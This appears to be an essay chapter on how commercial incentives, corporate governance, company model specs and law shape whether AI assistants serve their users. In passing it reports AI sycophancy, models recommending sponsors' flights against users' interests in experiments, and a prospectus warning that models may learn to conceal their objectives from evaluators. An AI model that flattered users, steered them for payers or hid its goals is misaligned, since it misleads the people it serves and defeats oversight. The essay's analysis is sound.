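The best example of commercial incentives favouring alignment is the training that turned text predictors into assistants. GPT-3 could continue a text but often didn't do what people asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on people's comparisons between answers. People then preferred a small trained version to the original, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original. OpenAI used similar training later that year for ChatGPT, which people were willing to pay for.

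Optimists argue that this pressure never went away. Businesses measure results and can switch suppliers, subscribers can cancel, and a company known for honesty has a valuable reputation to lose.

### Customers who can check the work

The argument is strongest for businesses that buy code or data analysis. Anthropic charges many of them by use, which gives it a reason to let its models write more than they need to. Yet *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the company's prospectus, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. At that rate, a customer has to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from it (1/0.6 = 1.67). Whether the saving came from lower prices or less text, Anthropic evidently thought that lowering customers' costs would bring in more business.

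Such customers also react when a model disappoints them. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a run of Claude models that people disliked, a strong rival from OpenAI, and Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data. This is one commentator's interpretation, and he says seasonal habits may also have contributed.

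An AI supplier can lose its lead even if few of its business customers leave. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in 2025 and found that 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the supplier they already had. Those who changed supplier mostly wanted better performance, not a lower price. But Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from half to a quarter in under two years, presumably because new projects went to whichever model was best at the time.

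Business customers can get a company to change its safety rules. Anthropic wants to monitor how people use its most capable models, because it has seen criminals steal customers' credentials and use them for attacks. Many businesses want their supplier to keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise, worked out with more than 100 customers, that stores the records in cloud systems the customer controls. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the models without Anthropic keeping any data. This protects their privacy better, but Anthropic is presumably less able to spot misuse in the meantime, and the people a cyberattack would harm took no part in the negotiations.

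A business customer may also want something that is bad for the person using its product. The travel site in the experiments by Wu and colleagues represented such a customer, which pays for a model and wants it to recommend sponsors' flights. Competition for that site's business rewards the model that follows its instructions. So markets reward alignment with the buyer's interests, and with the user's only when the two are the same or the buyer would suffer if its users left.

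### Can ordinary users leave?

A person who pays for their own assistant is both buyer and user. They gain by switching if

Monthly improvement × months of use > cost of moving

Suppose a rival's more candid advice is worth an extra $10 a month to a user, and switching takes $60 worth of time, mostly spent giving the new assistant information the old one had stored. The user breaks even after six months. Rivals have a reason to shorten that process, and Anthropic offers a tool that imports an assistant's memory of the user from a competitor. But users who can't tell that the advice is better will see no benefit in switching and will stay, however easy it is to leave.

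People do leave over things they can see. In late February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app had nearly quadrupled in a day. These users objected to a contract they could read about in the news, whereas a slow decline in the quality of personal advice would not make the news. ChatGPT also kept growing despite the protest.

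Anthropic's promise to keep advertising out of Claude comes closest to a market test of trust. The company promoted the promise with commercials during the Super Bowl in February 2026. According to a BNP Paribas analysis reported by CNBC, Claude's daily users rose by 11% after the game, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT. A funny commercial with an enormous audience would probably have attracted people whatever it promised, so the increase doesn't show that they came because Claude has no advertising. The gain was also modest in absolute terms. If Claude reaches about 5.4% of American internet users, as one forecast for 2026 estimated, an 11% increase is about 0.6 percentage points.

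There is little sign that advertising has driven users away from ChatGPT, which grew by about a third in the ten months after OpenAI began testing advertisements. But this growth is weak evidence of how people react to advertisements, because many users lived in countries without them for most of that time. Anthropic's promise not to show advertisements is fairly cheap, because the company earns most of its revenue from businesses.

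Free users are in the weakest position, because a company loses little when one leaves. It loses $240 a year when a subscriber paying $20 a month leaves, but less than a dollar when a free user does, if OpenAI's August advertising revenue is spread over all its users. It also saves the cost of the free user's computing. Some free users are worth far more, because they live where advertisers pay well or may later subscribe. Still, a product team that counts revenue has much less reason to worry about losing a free user than about losing a subscriber.

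Free users have more influence as a group. Google halved its mobile search advertising when long experiments showed that its users, who weren't paying for search, were learning to ignore the ads. Free users can also embarrass a company, and they helped to embarrass OpenAI before it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. Both corrections depended on a reaction that the company could measure or the public could see.

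Free users may benefit most from what paying customers demand. If a developer trains one model for everyone, a bank's demand for accurate figures also improves the answers a student gets for free. This probably explains much of the improvement in free assistants. Business demand helps less with personal questions, such as whether to resign or forgive a sister, because businesses rarely test a model on them before buying.

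### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company whose owners are willing to earn less can serve its users even where the market doesn't force it to. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, says it has arranged its ownership with something like this in mind. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, says that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

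Users are clearly among the people affected, and so is the colleague named in an angry resignation letter. But Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike this balance. A user who thinks Claude has put revenue first can't enforce the duty. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so the same limit applies to its users.

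*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who thinks the "real test" will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Kreps wonders whether American companies will loosen their models' guardrails as they compete with open Chinese models that are likely to tell people whatever they want. There is little precedent for how a public benefit corporation of Anthropic's size behaves under such pressure, because those already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

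Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors. In principle they can resist pressure for profit. Ortutay explains how far their power goes on a board of seven:

| Directors | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other stockholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates; a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

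If the trust and the founders disagree, the seventh director could decide the matter, and the trust can't appoint or remove that director on its own. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust also can't make everyday decisions for management. Choosing between two versions of a chat model is such a decision. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust good for governance in general but not for AI safety.

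So the founders' intentions matter more than the trust does. Their control means that outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to make Claude more flattering to improve next quarter's results. But whoever holds the votes, the company needs its revenue to keep growing very fast to meet its commitments to buy computing power. Mowshowitz puts these at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

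Anthropic is more open about danger in its prospectus than most companies are. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the document understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and he notes that the company won't slow its work on frontier models unless the rest of the industry does the same. The warnings also aren't promises, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves against later complaints from investors.

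### Rules that companies write for themselves

Both leading developers have written down how their models should treat users, OpenAI in its *Model Spec*. The October 2025 edition listed among its aims protecting the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm, which is a plain statement of the argument from reputation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes two commitments that address commercial pressure. The first is to "optimize model responses for user benefit and not revenue", and not for time on the site that does users no good. The second is never to use system messages in its own products "to intentionally compromise objectivity".

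These promises would rule out the most obvious kinds of sponsored steering in ChatGPT. The promise about system messages doesn't cover a travel site that builds on OpenAI's model and writes its own system messages. Someone at OpenAI also has to judge whether time spent on ChatGPT is beneficial, and they can't tell that from return visits.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company explained that models should serve what people value, and that instructions are usually the clearest sign of what that is. This approach guards against paternalism, but it also favours what users say they want, which suits OpenAI because its users say they want a friendlier assistant.

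Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to be sycophantic or to flatter, and adds that "it should not actively optimize for engagement or reliance". It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them. On its website, Anthropic says it measures sycophancy in its models because agreement may please people in the moment but "jeopardize their long-term wellbeing".

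Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that the company doesn't want Claude to value Anthropic's commercial success for its own sake. Anthropic does care about that success, which the same document calls "central to our mission" because it pays for research on the most advanced models. These positions are compatible, just as a firm can want to make money and still want its employees to give honest advice. But Claude doesn't choose which version of Claude to release, and the people who do need the revenue.

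Outsiders can test whether a model flatters users or favours sponsors, and Claude's results have been mixed. To check a promise about intentions, such as whether OpenAI trained a model for user benefit or for revenue, they would need the company's internal records. Neither document gives users a way to obtain those records or a remedy if the company breaks its promise.

### When a rule costs money

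Anthropic has kept at least one rule at considerable expense. It refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The prospectus warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere.

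The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, little more than 1% of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. The designation put much more business at risk, because companies that work for the military might have had to drop Claude. Anthropic also gained something from refusing, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart during the dispute. On balance, this is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a serious commercial risk to keep its word.

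This case is weaker evidence about flattery. The government openly asked Anthropic for something specific, and the company could say no. Nobody asks in writing for a model to become slightly more agreeable. That happens through small choices between versions, each of which looks reasonable, so there may never be a request to refuse. The rule also protected people whom a government might watch or attack, most of whom aren't Claude's users.

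### Zoë Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Two days later, on February 11, 2026, she explained why in a *New York Times* essay. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, she wrote, because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior motive. She worried that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet understands. She didn't consider advertising itself immoral, and she wrote that AI is so expensive that companies need the money.

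Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because a company that comes to depend on advertising has a growing incentive to override its own rules. She cited Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abandoned both.

OpenAI had already answered in the five advertising principles it published in January. A week before her essay, Sam Altman had also replied to Anthropic's commercials, writing that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, whereas OpenAI wants to bring AI to billions of people who can't pay for a subscription.

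Altman's point deserves weight, because an assistant does nothing for people who can't afford it. But his argument doesn't answer Hitzig, who accepted that somebody has to pay for free access and asked what would hold OpenAI to its promises once advertising revenue became important. OpenAI has since relaxed its rules on which advertisements it accepts and how it chooses among them. This is roughly the gradual loosening she predicted, although OpenAI hasn't withdrawn its promise that advertisements won't influence answers.

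She also proposed that businesses that profit from using AI to replace work could pay a surcharge to fund free access for everybody else, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in poor and rural areas. This would remove the advertiser from the relationship between company and user, though a company funded that way might still chase growth, as OpenAI did before it had any advertising. If a company does sell advertising, she wanted an independent body with real power over how it uses conversations, or a trust or cooperative that controls the data on users' behalf.

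### What the law covers

Legislators and regulators have begun to act on these incentives, mostly on behalf of children.

| Measure | What it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study of companion chatbots | How seven companies make money from engagement and check for harm, especially to the young | Orders sent in September 2025; a study, not a prosecution |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | In force since January 2026; annual reports to the state begin in July 2027 |
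| State attorneys general's letter to AI companies | "Sycophantic and delusional outputs" | Sent in December 2025; not binding |
| American and EU law on deceptive advertising | Undisclosed paid promotion | In force; written before chat assistants |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation that causes significant harm | In force since February 2025; fines possible since August 2025 |

The FTC sent its orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked for internal evidence that outsiders lack, including how the companies earn money from engagement and how they measure harm before and after a release. Such studies usually end in a public report but can take years. The FTC began a similar study of social media and video services in December 2020 and reported in September 2024, by which time the products had changed a good deal.

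At the end of September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a separate and more forceful FTC investigation. In mid-October, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also links these demands to safety incidents, so the subpoenas may never cover flattery or retention.

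SB 243 requires companies to disclose that their companion chatbots are software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. An early draft also addressed the commercial incentive itself by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but the legislature removed that requirement.

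A second Californian bill, AB 1064, would have gone further by barring children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of several kinds of harm, including putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using such products. His concern was reasonable, because nearly every model tested so far gives in to users some of the time, and a company could hardly promise that its own was incapable of doing so.

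In their letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Replika's maker, 42 attorneys general asked the companies to let outsiders audit their models for sycophancy and to keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue. The second request is the most precise official statement of the problem so far. The letter isn't binding, but its signatories enforce consumer protection laws, and eight states sued OpenAI ten months later.

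Disclosure law already covers much chatbot advertising. In the United States, the FTC can treat an advertisement as deceptive if people would take it for impartial content. Its staff wrote in 2023 that people should know when an AI product steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship. European consumer law has a similar ban on disguised promotion. These laws cover secret payments for recommendations, if anybody can prove that the payment changed the answer. Even then, disclosure may not protect people much, because labels did little to make a chatbot less persuasive in experiments.

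Article 5 of the AI Act goes beyond disclosure and bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. The ban applies even if the company didn't mean to distort anyone's behaviour. But the technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover an assistant that talked a desperate person into a payday loan, but it wouldn't cover one that steered readers towards sponsored novels. The Act doesn't treat ordinary lawful advertising as manipulative in itself. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

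The main gap in these measures is that they don't cover everyday release decisions. A company can still choose the version of a general assistant that adults return to more often, even if its own data suggest that this version gives them worse advice.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would fill that gap with the duty of loyalty that lawyers and doctors owe their clients, which requires them to put clients' interests before their own and avoid conflicts between the two. Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that online companies holding sensitive information about people should owe them similar duties. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *AI loyalty* (2020), arguing that a system that advises someone should work for that person and that its makers should design it to avoid conflicts of interest.

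The case for a legal duty to act in users' interests is stronger for assistants than it was for social networks. People ask an assistant for advice, tell it private things and often can't judge the answer. The law holds doctors to a higher standard than shopkeepers for the same reasons. Like other kinds of liability for bad advice, the duty would also give a company a financial reason to turn sponsors away.

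Lina Khan and David Pozen made the main objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of these companies already owe a duty to stockholders. If a company makes money by holding people's attention for advertisers, its interests conflict with its users' interests every day, and a doctor in that position would have to give up the practice. Khan and Pozen expected that courts would settle for a weak version of the duty, which would make the business model look respectable without changing it. They preferred to regulate the business model directly.

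Balkin answers that stockholders are entitled only to the profits a company can lawfully make, so a statute creating the duty would take priority over their interests. This addresses the legal conflict but not the concern that the duty would be weak. Congress has not passed the Data Care Act, a bill of this kind first introduced in 2018.

It is also hard to say what a duty of loyalty would require. If a user asks for help with a resignation letter, two careful advisers could disagree about whether a loyal assistant should polish it or urge the user to wait. A company afraid of being sued might make its assistant refuse to discuss careers at all. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. It could forbid payments that affect an answer, and forbid a company from keeping a version of a model because it earns more when the company's own evidence shows that it is worse for users. A court could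 decide from documents whether a company had broken either rule, without having to judge whether a user should have resigned.

Loyalty to the user also needs a limit. A lawyer may not help a client commit fraud. An assistant with the same duty could tell the letter's writer how to make a fair complaint about the colleague, but would have to decline to invent a false one.
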